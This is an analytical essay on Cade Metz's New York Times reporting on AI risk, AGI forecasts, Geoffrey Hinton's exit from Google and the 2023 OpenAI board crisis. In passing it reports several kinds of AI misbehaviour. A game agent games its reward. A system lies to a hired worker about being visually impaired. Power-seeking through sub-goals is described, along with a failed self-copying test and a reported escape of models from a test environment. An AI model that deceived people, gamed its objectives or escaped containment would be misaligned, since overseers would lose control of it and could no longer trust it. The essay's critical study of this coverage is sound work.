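# Cade Metz's AI reporting at The New York Times, 2018–2025

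## Who Cade Metz is and how he first reported on AI risk, 2018–2022

Cade Metz is an American technology reporter who has covered artificial intelligence for The New York Times since 2017. According to the Duke English Department's *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent* (2021), he earned an English degree at Duke University, where he also took courses in mathematics and programming, then spent a decade at PC Magazine before becoming US editor of The Register, a British technology news site. He then spent six years at Wired. When the Times hired him, its business editor, Dean Murphy, told colleagues in a memo that Metz reads technical papers for fun "and understands them" (reprinted in Roush, *NY Times hires Metz to cover emerging tech*). Murphy added that Metz was already working on a book about a small group of AI researchers who had moved into the biggest technology companies.

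Metz covers AI, driverless cars, robotics and virtual reality. He says in his Times biography that he aims to spot advances "before most people are aware of them", but after it has become clear that they will matter in everyday life. That rule is sensible for covering speech recognition but works less well for the dangers of a machine nobody has built, because the people who worry about those dangers want them discussed long before anything is clear.

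### The terms of the argument

Most of the AI that Metz writes about is deep learning, which uses layered programs called neural networks. These programs learn from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by hand. In an example Metz has used for years, a network learns to recognise a cat by finding patterns in thousands of cat photos.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would match humans across most mental tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the confusion in press coverage comes from treating three separate beliefs as one: that superintelligence is possible, that it is close, and that it would be deadly.

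Two overlapping communities took the risk seriously early. The Rationalists, who formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays and the site LessWrong, discussed AI risk years before ChatGPT. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, became a large funder of AI safety work. Many Rationalists and people in the technology industry read Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Metz wrote a disputed article about the blog in 2021.

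### The feud over killer robots

*Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 9 June 2018) opens with a dinner at Zuckerberg's house in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014. Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, thought Musk was being alarmist about AI. He, two researchers from Facebook's AI lab and two other executives tried to persuade Musk otherwise, but Musk did not change his mind. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," he told them.

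The quotation comes from Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab and so worked for Zuckerberg, the host. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail, so the account, which nobody had reported before, appears to rest on one side's memory of a conversation three and a half years earlier. It is probably accurate, since Musk had tweeted much the same thing that August, but readers get his argument only as remembered by a listener who was not persuaded.

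The story then moves to January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, held a private conference at the Asilomar Hotel on the Californian coast. Metz had covered the meeting for Wired, where he wrote mostly about jobs. In *The AI threat isn't Skynet, it's the death of the middle class* (2017), he quoted the economist Andrew McAfee, who was "less concerned with Terminator scenarios" than with disappearing middle-class work. For the Times, he chose to describe a nine-person panel on superintelligence. Someone asked each panelist whether it was possible, and they all said yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No" and got a knowing laugh.

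It's a good anecdote, and it hides something. The programme from the Future of Life Institute (2017) lists the panel, which included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Bart Selman of Cornell and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind. These are AI researchers, and in Metz's telling nobody on the stage gave a sincere no. (Scott Alexander was at the conference too. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) he protested that he was totally unqualified to attend, and described sharing a car with a UN chemical weapons inspector.)

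The best documented scene in the article took place in Palm Springs in March 2018, at a conference hosted by Jeff Bezos of Amazon. The Times had a recording, and Jack Nicas contributed reporting from the town. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, argued that an arms race in AI might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, replied, "This is something you have made up." He implied that no evidence could prove Harris right or wrong. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, then criticized Harris from the stage for three minutes. He said that existing systems were so limited that spending so much time on superintelligence made no sense. He added that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the worry was "very much a fringe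 argument".

Etzioni made two claims, one about the limits of AI in 2018 and one about who was worried. The first was fair enough. The second could be checked, but Metz ended the scene on it without a reply. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, had set out a research agenda on accidents in machine learning two years earlier. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI published joint work on teaching systems through human feedback (DeepMind, 2017). None of this proves that those researchers feared extinction. Amodei and colleagues defined their subject as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, which includes much less serious failures. So Etzioni was wrong if he meant that working scientists had left the safety of AI to philosophers. If he meant only the fear of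 superintelligence, a survey of the field could have settled it, but neither he nor Metz cited one.

Metz frames the piece in the line under the headline, which presents two moguls disagreeing over "something that doesn't exist yet". He sums up Musk's fear in one sentence, that machines smarter than humans could turn against us, and follows it with three film titles. He presents the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the case at length, as a man whose influence some would call fear-mongering, and doesn't quote him or explain his argument. Musk gets a section as "The Imperfect Messenger", because a few weeks after the dinner he phoned LeCun for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. That is a reasonable criticism of Musk, but it has no bearing on whether he was right about AI.

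Metz came closest to explaining how AI could become dangerous when he described a boat-racing game. OpenAI had trained a system to play it by rewarding it for points, and the system collected points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Metz called this the kind of unpredictability that raises grave concerns. More exactly, the system did what its designers rewarded, but they had rewarded the wrong thing. Amodei and colleagues call this family of problems the wrong objective function, because the quantity a system learns to maximise is not what its makers want. Much of the serious argument for worry is that the same thing could happen with a very capable system. Metz could have explained that to Times readers in another two sentences.

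But the article's ending is more sympathetic to Musk. After the 2017 exchange in which Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" and Musk called Zuckerberg's understanding "limited", Metz wrote that people in the industry might mock Musk's Chicken Little routine but "seem to be moving toward his point of view". As evidence, he cited Google's work on images that fool computer vision, warnings about fake video, and the new safety groups at DeepMind and OpenAI, though only the safety groups have much to do with superintelligence. He ended with Hassabis, who thought both billionaires were extreme and wanted to use the calm years to prepare. This ending is more thoughtful than the headline suggests, and a better guide to the next five years than Etzioni's speech.

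Within two days, one reader, Berninger (2018), objected in *NYTimes*, a post to a technology mailing list, that Musk and Zuckerberg both expect computers to surpass humans, and that the real debate is whether this will ever happen. Berninger was sure it wouldn't. He was right, at least, that a feud between two rich men poorly represents the disagreement. Zuckerberg's quoted complaint was about panicking too early, so readers can infer little from it about whether he thought superintelligence was impossible.

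### The pioneers and the laboratories

Metz likes to open with a scene and the people who were there. His 22 July 2019 report on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI begins in a restaurant. As the waitress approaches, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, holds up his phone to show the figure $1,000,000,000 in a contract. The Irish Times ran the syndicated piece as *How $1bn from Microsoft could help to mimic the brain*.

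Metz then described Altman's plan. OpenAI had beaten the best human players at the video game Dota 2 with software agents that learned by trial and error, over more than 45,000 years' worth of play. Altman thought the same approach could rebuild human intelligence with enough data and computing power, and OpenAI would spend most of Microsoft's money on computing power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared the pursuit of AGI to his company's work on quantum computers.

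Metz then wrote that most experts put AGI decades or even centuries away, if it arrives at all, but he cited no survey. Etzioni said, "We are no closer to AGI than we have ever been." Geoffrey Hinton, a leading figure in deep learning, called AGI "too big a problem" and wondered why anyone needed it. (In 2023 Hinton would leave Google and warn of the danger himself.) Metz balances the two sides conscientiously, but only on whether AGI will come. Whether it would be safe gets a passing allusion to Musk and one sentence from Altman. The Irish Times' separate report of the same deal, *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*, explains in its second paragraph that OpenAI's founders had feared AI would end up destroying the human race. Metz was not alone in describing a split between believers and doubters, since Fortune described AGI in Silicon Valley as "a kind of religious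 argument".

Four months before the Microsoft deal, Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In The New York Times' *Three Pioneers in Artificial Intelligence Win Turing Award* (2019), Metz presented the award as a story of outsiders proved right. Hinton took up neural networks in the early 1970s, when most of the field had turned against them and his own doctoral adviser doubted the choice. Their weekly meetings sometimes ended in shouting matches. In 2004, with less than $400,000 of Canadian research money, Hinton set up a research programme on neural networks and invited LeCun and Bengio to join. By 2010 he and his students were helping Microsoft, IBM and Google improve speech recognition. The article doesn't mention risk, but Metz did write, in his own voice, that these systems were "still a very long way from true intelligence", and he cited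 Bengio's view that the toolbox needed fundamental additions.

Sixteen months after Etzioni said AGI was no closer, Metz wrote about GPT-3, a system that had surprised its own designers. OpenAI unveiled it in 2020, after training it on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word in a sequence. In *Meet GPT-3. It Has Learned to Code (and Blog and Argue)* (2020), Metz explained why this mattered. Given a few examples of a task, GPT-3 could often do it, while older models needed thousands of examples and hours of extra training. When a designer showed it descriptions of phone apps with matching code, it began writing such code itself. Metz also reported that it produced racist and sexist text, lost track of conversations, and failed about as often as it succeeded.

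Metz listed bias and disinformation as the dangers, and both were real. But he used one of his main interviewees, Dario Amodei, only to explain the technology, though Amodei was then OpenAI's vice president for research and the first-named author of the 2016 safety agenda. Amodei said the approach might be close to running out of "juice" and that machines able to mimic the brain would need entirely new ideas. Later models built on the same foundation proved that the approach could go much further. Still, the caution in the article came from inside the lab as much as from its critics, and Metz can hardly be blamed for underrating the method when the man scaling it up was hedging too.

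His account of DeepMind's protein work, published six days later, has held up best. Proteins are strings of chemical units that fold into shapes. The shape determines what a protein can do, and finding it by experiment could take years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shape from the string. The New York Times (2020) reported both the result and its limits. AlphaFold's accuracy rivalled that of experiments on about two-thirds of the proteins in an international contest, and it would affect only a small part of the long process of finding drugs. Metz quoted the contest's organiser and a German biologist who had tried for a decade to determine one protein's shape, then did it with AlphaFold in half an hour. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024, and according to Fortune (2025), many graduate students in biology now learn AlphaFold as a standard tool.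 This story was easier to get right because the contest's outside judges had measured progress in the field for 25 years, whereas a reporter asking how close AGI is can only compare people's opinions.

### *Genius Makers*

The book that Murphy mentioned in his memo, *Genius Makers: The Mavericks Who Brought AI to Google, Facebook, and the World*, came out on 16 March 2021. It covers the same people as the newspaper stories at greater length and draws on more than 400 interviews over eight years. Metz told the Duke English Department that a book can give readers the full picture, of which an article offers only a glimpse.

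Reviewers enjoyed the book's characters but disagreed about its ideas. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI’s humble beginnings and potentially sinister future* (2021), the reviewer wrote that Metz gave AGI's advocates their due but "clearly sides with" people who think it may never come and would rather deal with present harms. In the Financial Times' *Genius Makers, by Cade Metz*, John Thornhill made nearly the opposite complaint, that the researchers' ambition to build AGI, which "scares the wits out of many observers", went "largely unchallenged".

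Both can be right, because a writer may let the reader see whose side he is on and still never press the other side on what it plans to do. One review excerpted by Book Marks describes *Genius Makers* as more about the people who built AI than about the technology or its good and bad effects. The Geneva Observer's review summed up the cast as "a battle of oversized egos". In a book like that, belief in AGI becomes a character trait of Altman or Hassabis. The June 2018 article has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

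### The chatbot that was not sentient

In June 2022 Google put an engineer named Blake Lemoine on leave. He had decided that LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot, was conscious and had a soul. Metz and Nico Grant wrote the Times news story, which the Deccan Herald reprinted. They reported that Lemoine based his claims on his religious beliefs, that hundreds of Google staff had talked to the same system and concluded otherwise, and that most experts thought sentient computers were very far off. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, began by observing that if AI researchers could agree on anything, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

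Two months later Metz returned to the subject, alone and in the first person, in *A.I. Is Not Sentient. Why Do People Say It Is?* (Metz, 2022). The article opens with another scene, in which a robot in a purple wig sings with a jazz band near Seattle. The robot's maker believed for a few minutes that it was sentient. Metz's explanation was partly about researchers, who "live with one foot in the future" and have overpromised since the 1950s, and partly about everyone else. In the 1960s people confided in Eliza, a program that mostly turned their statements back into questions. Margaret Mitchell, who helped found Google's AI ethics team, feared that much better chatbots would "prey on people". This part of the explanation still holds, as Scientific American's *AI isn’t conscious* describes a growing number of users who see their chatbots as somehow alive.

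But Metz also treated the danger of AI as though it depended on awareness. He wrote that science fiction had trained people to worry that machines would become aware "and somehow do us harm", but a machine can do harm without being aware. The boat in OpenAI's racing game rammed other boats even though, as far as anyone knows, it felt nothing. Metz gave two sentences to the people who had thought longest about this risk, describing "a sprawling online community" now called "Rationalists or Effective Altruists" that had begun exploring in the early 2000s whether AI would one day destroy the world. That merges two movements, and effective altruism started later and largely out of an effort to compare charities. He then told readers that there were "far more immediate — and more real — concerns", chiefly disinformation. "More immediate" was a defensible judgment in August 2022, but he hadn't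 supported "more real". He had shown only that chatbots lacked feelings, and the people worried about extinction had mostly never claimed that chatbots had them.

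## Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the dispute over how near the danger is, 2023–2025

In August 2022 Metz had called disinformation a more real concern than the destruction of the world. Nine months later he heard the graver warning from Geoffrey Hinton, whose standing as an AI researcher made it harder to dismiss than the same warning from a philosopher or a blogger. On 1 May 2023, in *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, Metz reported that Hinton had resigned from Google after more than a decade so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. In an interview the week before in his dining room in Toronto, Hinton, who was 75, told Metz that a part of him now regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have.

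Metz presented Hinton's fears roughly from the most immediate to the most distant. Hinton feared that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person could no longer tell what was true. He thought chatbots, which already helped paralegals, translators and personal assistants, might replace them. Later systems might threaten humanity, because AI often learns unexpected behaviour from the data it analyses and people were starting to let it run the code it wrote. Hinton also expected the competition between Google and Microsoft to become a global race that only global regulation could stop. He doubted that such regulation would work, because nobody can tell whether a country is building AI in secret.

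The passage that mattered most was about time. Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and he told Metz, "Obviously, I no longer think that." He had changed his mind in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained much larger systems. The article gives no new date and no odds of catastrophe. (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes as if Hinton had given the Times odds of 10 to 20 percent. He hadn't.)

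Hinton had already said some of this publicly. In March, while still at Google, he told CBS News that he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take "20 years or less". He also called it "not inconceivable" that AI could come to threaten humanity, according to Fox News' *Lawmakers consider regulations on artificial intelligence*. Metz was the first to report Hinton's resignation, which made people take notice of these views.

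The Times article reports that Hinton was frightened and roughly when he became so, but it explains little about why a machine would become dangerous. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), a Spectator interview that began ten minutes after the Times published, gives much more of his reasoning. Hinton told Lazarus that people will let AI systems set their own sub-goals because that makes the systems efficient. More control makes almost any goal easier to reach, so a system may start to seek power though nobody asked it to. Hinton compared it to a baby who keeps dropping a spoon to make its mother pick it up.

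### The correction

Hinton objected on Twitter the same day, writing that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) carried the tweet in full.

In his third paragraph, Metz gave almost exactly the reason that Hinton gives in the tweet. But in the paragraph before it, he wrote that Hinton was joining "a growing chorus of critics" of the big technology companies, and further down he wrote that Hinton had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Both passages would lead readers to expect criticism of Google. But Metz also quoted Hinton calling Google a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year,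 and explained that Microsoft had put pressure on Google by adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Hinton's complaint was therefore fair about a sentence or two but a little hard on the article as a whole. Readers of the San Juan Daily Star had more reason to be misled, because its shortened version left out the "proper steward" passage, Hinton's old estimate of 30 to 50 years, and the line about experts who disagreed with him.

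Hinton's motives were more mixed than either the article or the tweet suggests. He told Lazarus that they were "complicated": he was finding the technical work harder at his age, he censored himself while he worked for a company, and he wanted to praise Google, which he could do more credibly from outside. *Heed the warning signs*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that he had made the same point about credibility to MIT Technology Review. In an interview with Zhao (2025) he said he had always planned to retire at 75 and "didn't leave Google just to speak freely", but had timed his exit so that he could talk to the Times on 1 May. Metz can't be faulted for missing this, since Hinton gave the simpler reason in 2023, in both the interview and the tweet that corrected it.

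The evidence that Hinton regretted his work is weaker. In an interview that paserbyp (2023) reposted on a blog within the week, Hinton said the Times reporter had "tried very hard" to get him to say he had regrets. He eventually said he might have slight ones, "which got reported that I had regrets". Metz did write "a part of him", which is close to "slight". But on the day of publication Hinton told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets", and gave the same excuse about somebody else doing it. Much the same words come across as remorse in the Times and as indifference in The Spectator. By October he was saying he had no regrets at all, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*. If Hinton's account of the interview is right, Metz reported the answer fairly but left out how hard he had pressed for it.

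### How far the story travelled

Other outlets picked up the story within hours. Fortune (2023) dropped the word "partly" from Hinton's regret, writing on the same day that he "regrets the work he has devoted his life to". Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* kept "partly" and credited Metz with the first report. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* said he had quit to criticise the industry more freely, then added his clarification. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) also included the clarification, in its second paragraph. The correction therefore spread with the story. Hinton went on CNN and said he wanted to "sort of blow the whistle". Four weeks later Metz interviewed him for the Times podcast, in an episode called *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (The Daily,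 2023).

It is much harder to establish whether any of this changed public opinion, because worldwide attention to AI was already rising and the article was only one of several prominent AI events that spring. In March more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Hinton did not sign it, and many who did were not worried about extinction, according to Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of that year's "AI panic". Sam Altman testified before the US Senate on 16 May. On 30 May, the day the podcast episode came out, Hinton, Altman, Demis Hassabis and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as Goudarzi (2023) reported.

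Search figures can't separate the effects of these events. An unsigned item on this.kiji.is reports 17 million searches for "AI" in January 2023 and 42 million in May, but it attributes the increases to chatbot releases.

The best series of polls comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of the subject. It asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counted how many named AI without prompting. Otto, who calls the method rough, reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that 7 percent did so in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest survey. The five-point rise between the first two surveys came before Hinton resigned. The three-point rise over the next year would reflect the combined effect of his warning, Altman's testimony and the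 extinction statement, but with about 300 people per survey, a change that small could easily be chance.

*AI x-risk in the news* measured readers' and viewers' concern before and after single items from outlets including The Economist, CNN, Time and Fox News. Concern rose after each item, most of all after those from The Economist and CNN. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 people before and after they read a packet of three texts on the dangers of AI. One of the texts appears to be Metz's article, which the paper cites. Afterwards the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The results on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not. The study was inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers'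 views about humans losing control of AI, which was Hinton's main worry. The packet had no comparison group of its own, and the other two texts may account for most of the changes.

Counts of news stories don't settle the question either. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), found a massive increase in coverage after ChatGPT's release but cautioned that their method could not establish causes. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) put existential risk at 6.7 percent of North American coverage of AI's risks and 9 percent of European coverage, while broader harms to society made up half the North American total. No study isolates the effect of the Hinton story. It probably made the subject more respectable, but that is an inference from Hinton's standing in the field. Reach is also a poor guide to merit. Lichtenberg notes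 that Jacob Coxon, a much less eminent researcher, drew more than 100 million views in September 2026 with a similar warning on leaving the AI company Anthropic, and he attributes that largely to an audience already angry about data centres.

### How Metz qualified the warning

Metz later said that he had pushed back on much of what Hinton told him and that his articles reported the disagreement of Hinton's students. His article of 1 May covers that disagreement in one sentence, which says that many other experts, "including many of his students and colleagues", call the threat hypothetical. Metz names none of them and gives none of their reasons. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* at least reported that Hinton's fellow prizewinners, LeCun and Bengio, did not quite agree with him.

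Bengio's view was changing, though. In Metz's June 2023 explainer, *How Could A.I. Destroy Humanity?*, which the Oman Observer reprinted, Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, said that existing systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk. "But in one, two, five years? There is too much uncertainty." Oren Etzioni, the sceptic from the 2018 feud article, had not changed his view and thought "hypothetical" was too polite a word for the risk.

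The explainer is the most useful thing Metz wrote on the subject in these years, because it tries to answer the question in its title. It describes how companies could give AI systems more and more autonomy and connect them to power grids, stock markets and weapons, until people could no longer switch them off. Metz explains the old thought experiment in which a machine told to make paper clips turns everything, including people, into paper clip factories. He then looks for signs of such behaviour in real software. AutoGPT, a program that let a chatbot pursue goals such as "make some money", tended to get stuck in loops. Another system failed to copy itself even when researchers gave it everything it needed. But in another test, a system hired a person online to solve a Captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the person asked whether it was a robot, the system claimed to be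 visually impaired.

Metz presents that lie as unexpected behaviour that AI picks up from having more data than its makers can understand. This explanation is incomplete, because the lie also got the system past an obstacle to the task it had been given. It is a small example of Hinton's point about sub-goals, but Metz doesn't make the connection. He also says the warnings have been "notably light on details". That was true of a one-sentence statement, but some of the people behind it had been publishing details for years. He calls the Rationalists "a community of believers", and two years later he built an argument on the word "believers".

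### Why AGI was unlikely soon

By May 2025 the heads of several AI companies were predicting AGI within a few years. Metz replied in *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, which Slashdot quoted at length. The article named one of Hinton's former students who disagreed with him, Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere who had also worked at Google. "The technology we're building today is not sufficient to get there," Frosst said. He argued that current systems predict the next most likely word or pixel, and that people do something very different.

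Metz backed him with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a 40-year-old academic society. More than three-quarters of the respondents thought the methods behind today's technology were unlikely to lead to AGI. That is much better evidence than the unsourced "most experts" in his 2019 report on OpenAI. However, the question was about methods, and a respondent could expect current methods to fail and still think somebody would find better ones quickly. Metz acknowledged that the missing idea "could arrive tomorrow", but wrote, without offering evidence, that the industry would then need years to develop it.

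The article both describes existing machines and forecasts what future ones will do, and its descriptions were already doubtful. Metz wrote that scientists had no hard evidence that AI could do even simple things such as "recognizing irony or feeling empathy". Recognising irony is easy to test, though it may be impossible to test whether a machine feels anything. Two years earlier, Hinton had told Lazarus that he was shocked by a Google system that could explain why a joke was funny. Metz also wrote that humans can dream up ideas the world has never seen, while machines "typically repeat or enhance what they have seen before".

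He judged that the optimists relied on "statistical extrapolations — and wishful thinking".

### "An argument based on faith"

Three months later, in audio commentary accompanying his August 2025 article on the Rationalists, Metz cited no statistics. He said that many people in Silicon Valley expected AI to match the human brain soon, "even though we have no hard evidence that will happen", and added, "It's an argument based on faith."

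The blogger Zack M. Davis put this to Metz in an interview on 12 August and published the transcript, under the name ZMD, as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Davis had criticised the Rationalists himself and wasn't asking for a flattering article. He objected that they had written hundreds of thousands of words of argument, and that an uncertain argument about probabilities differs from a leap of faith. "I didn't say that," Metz answered, although a minute earlier he had used the words "leap of faith" about the case for AI destroying humanity. He argued that nobody knows how to build human-level AI, that some people still promise it within a year or two, and that his job is to explain this gap to laypeople in plain language.

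Davis then cited a measurement by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR times how long people take to complete a set of tasks and checks which of those tasks the models can complete. The length of task that models could manage was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a system that can handle an hour's work today would handle about eleven hours' work in two years. The figures don't show that the doubling will continue, or that success on METR's tasks carries over to messier work. But they come from tests of existing machines, and Davis was right that people can dispute the method or the extrapolation without calling either one faith.

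Metz first answered that trend lines sometimes slow down or stop, which is true and is the proper objection to any extrapolation. He also said that these trends were "logarithmic, they're not exponential", and Davis did not correct him. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals is growing exponentially; a logarithmic scale is just the usual way to plot it. Metz's second answer was that the same lab had found that AI slowed programmers down. The result was real, and awkward for enthusiasts, but it concerned whether people worked faster with AI tools, whereas the doubling concerned what the models could finish by themselves. A model may complete a long test task alone and still waste the time of an expert who has to check its work on a familiar project. The second study therefore gave good reason to doubt that test scores would turn into productivity, but it was only weak evidence that the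 scores had stopped rising.

Davis also brought up Hinton, who by then put his own impression of the existential threat above 50 percent and whose concern plainly did not come from Rationalist fan fiction. Metz told him to go back and read the 2023 article and listen to the podcast. He said that many people who work on the same technology "completely disagree on what is happening" and that readers need to know that. Readers do need to know it, and it is a fair summary of the field in 2025, but the commentary had described only one side of the disagreement as faith.

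### How the forecasts have held up

Metz's sentence about machines repeating what they have seen now looks the least accurate. In the month he wrote it, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models that found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers with fewer multiplications than a well-known method from 1969. In July 2025, weeks before the commentary about faith, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Such models still start out by learning to predict text, so Frosst's description of the method remains accurate, but it now gives little indication of what the method can't do.

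The trend that Davis cited also continued through the rest of 2025, with the best models able to complete increasingly long tasks in METR's tests. If Metz's caution is read as a forecast that progress was about to level off, these results count against it.

His forecast that AGI was unlikely soon has not been proved wrong. AI's success in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, doesn't show that it can do most mental work. Some people told Metz in the summer of 2025 that human-level AI was a year or two away, and their forecast can't be called wrong until the summer of 2027.

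The 2023 explainer has held up better than the later pieces, mainly because Metz wrote in it that the limits of existing systems could be fixed in time. The system in his example could not copy itself even with every resource it needed. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them.

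## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Metz's reporting on why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman is easier to judge than his forecasts about AGI, because most of the people involved have since testified under oath about the firing.

In November 2023 a nonprofit board of six still controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 16 November four of the six voted in secret to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the independent directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They told Altman by video call the next day, and said publicly only that he "was not consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to the company, offered to hire both men. More than 700 of the 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter saying they might follow.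 By late on 21 November Altman had his job back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were leaving the board.

### How the explanation changed

Metz's first explanation of the firing appeared the next day. The News International and the Deccan Herald both ran it under the title *The fear and tension that led to Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI*. Metz (2023) wrote that ChatGPT's success had raised tensions inside the company and that Sutskever was increasingly worried about the dangers of the technology. Sutskever had helped set up a team to look for ways of keeping later versions from doing harm. Altman was open to those concerns but also wanted to stay ahead of much larger competitors.

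The same article contained evidence against its own headline. OpenAI had told its employees that the removal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent that message and blamed "a breakdown in communication", according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Lightcap had no vote on the board, so Metz had some reason not to treat his memo as conclusive. But other outlets repeated the article's claims about fear rather than the memo's explanation. WDBO, a Florida radio station, credited the Times with the news that Altman and Sutskever had clashed over the risks of AI and the rush to sell it. The Washington Post independently reported much the same story in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, by De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023).

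Metz had much better evidence three days later, when he and his colleagues Mickle and Isaac reported in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (21 November) that Altman and the board had been bickering for more than a year. In a blog post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison called it the first reporting he had seen that offered "a glimmer of an explanation".

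The strongest item was an email from Altman to colleagues, which the Times had seen. In October, the Georgetown University think tank where Toner worked had published a paper she co-wrote on how the public can judge the intentions of AI developers. The paper praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, for holding back a chatbot and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Altman wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. Senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether Toner should go.

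The reporters also described a deadlock over board seats. Three directors had left in 2023, and the remaining six vetted four candidates for one of the seats but agreed on none of them. Altman and Brockman opposed other directors in this dispute.

OpenAI's staff had complained in their letter that the board thought destroying the company could be "consistent with the mission". Metz and his colleagues reported that Toner had said this on a video call hours after the firing. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told the directors that they were endangering the company and violating their responsibilities. Toner disagreed, saying that the board's duty was to make sure that AI benefits humanity and that destroying the company could be consistent with that. The reporters also wrote that the board thought OpenAI would be stronger without Altman.

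Tripp Mickle, Metz, Mike Isaac and Karen Weise published the fullest account on 9 December, drawing on interviews with more than 25 people. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted it as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. The article turned Toner's remark into a direct quotation and dropped the sentence about OpenAI being stronger without Altman, which made her sound more willing to wreck the company than she had in November. In his deposition, Sutskever paraphrased the remark in much the same way and added that he thought she had put it "even more directly than that", so the Times didn't invent her bluntness. But she was answering an accusation about the consequences of the firing, so her remark is weak evidence of why the board acted.

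The December article also reported a dispute that bears on Altman's honesty. People with knowledge of the conversations told the Times that after the argument over the paper, Altman phoned other directors and said that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". The Times also printed an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that her account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection", and did not say which version was correct.

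In The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, a source similarly said that the directors compared notes and found that Altman had misrepresented some of them as supporting Toner's removal. McCauley repeated her side in testimony that a jury heard in May 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She is the best witness to what she wanted, so Altman's reported statement about her was probably untrue. It is harder to know whether he lied or misunderstood her, because he made the statement to someone else.

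### Fear of AI, or distrust of Altman

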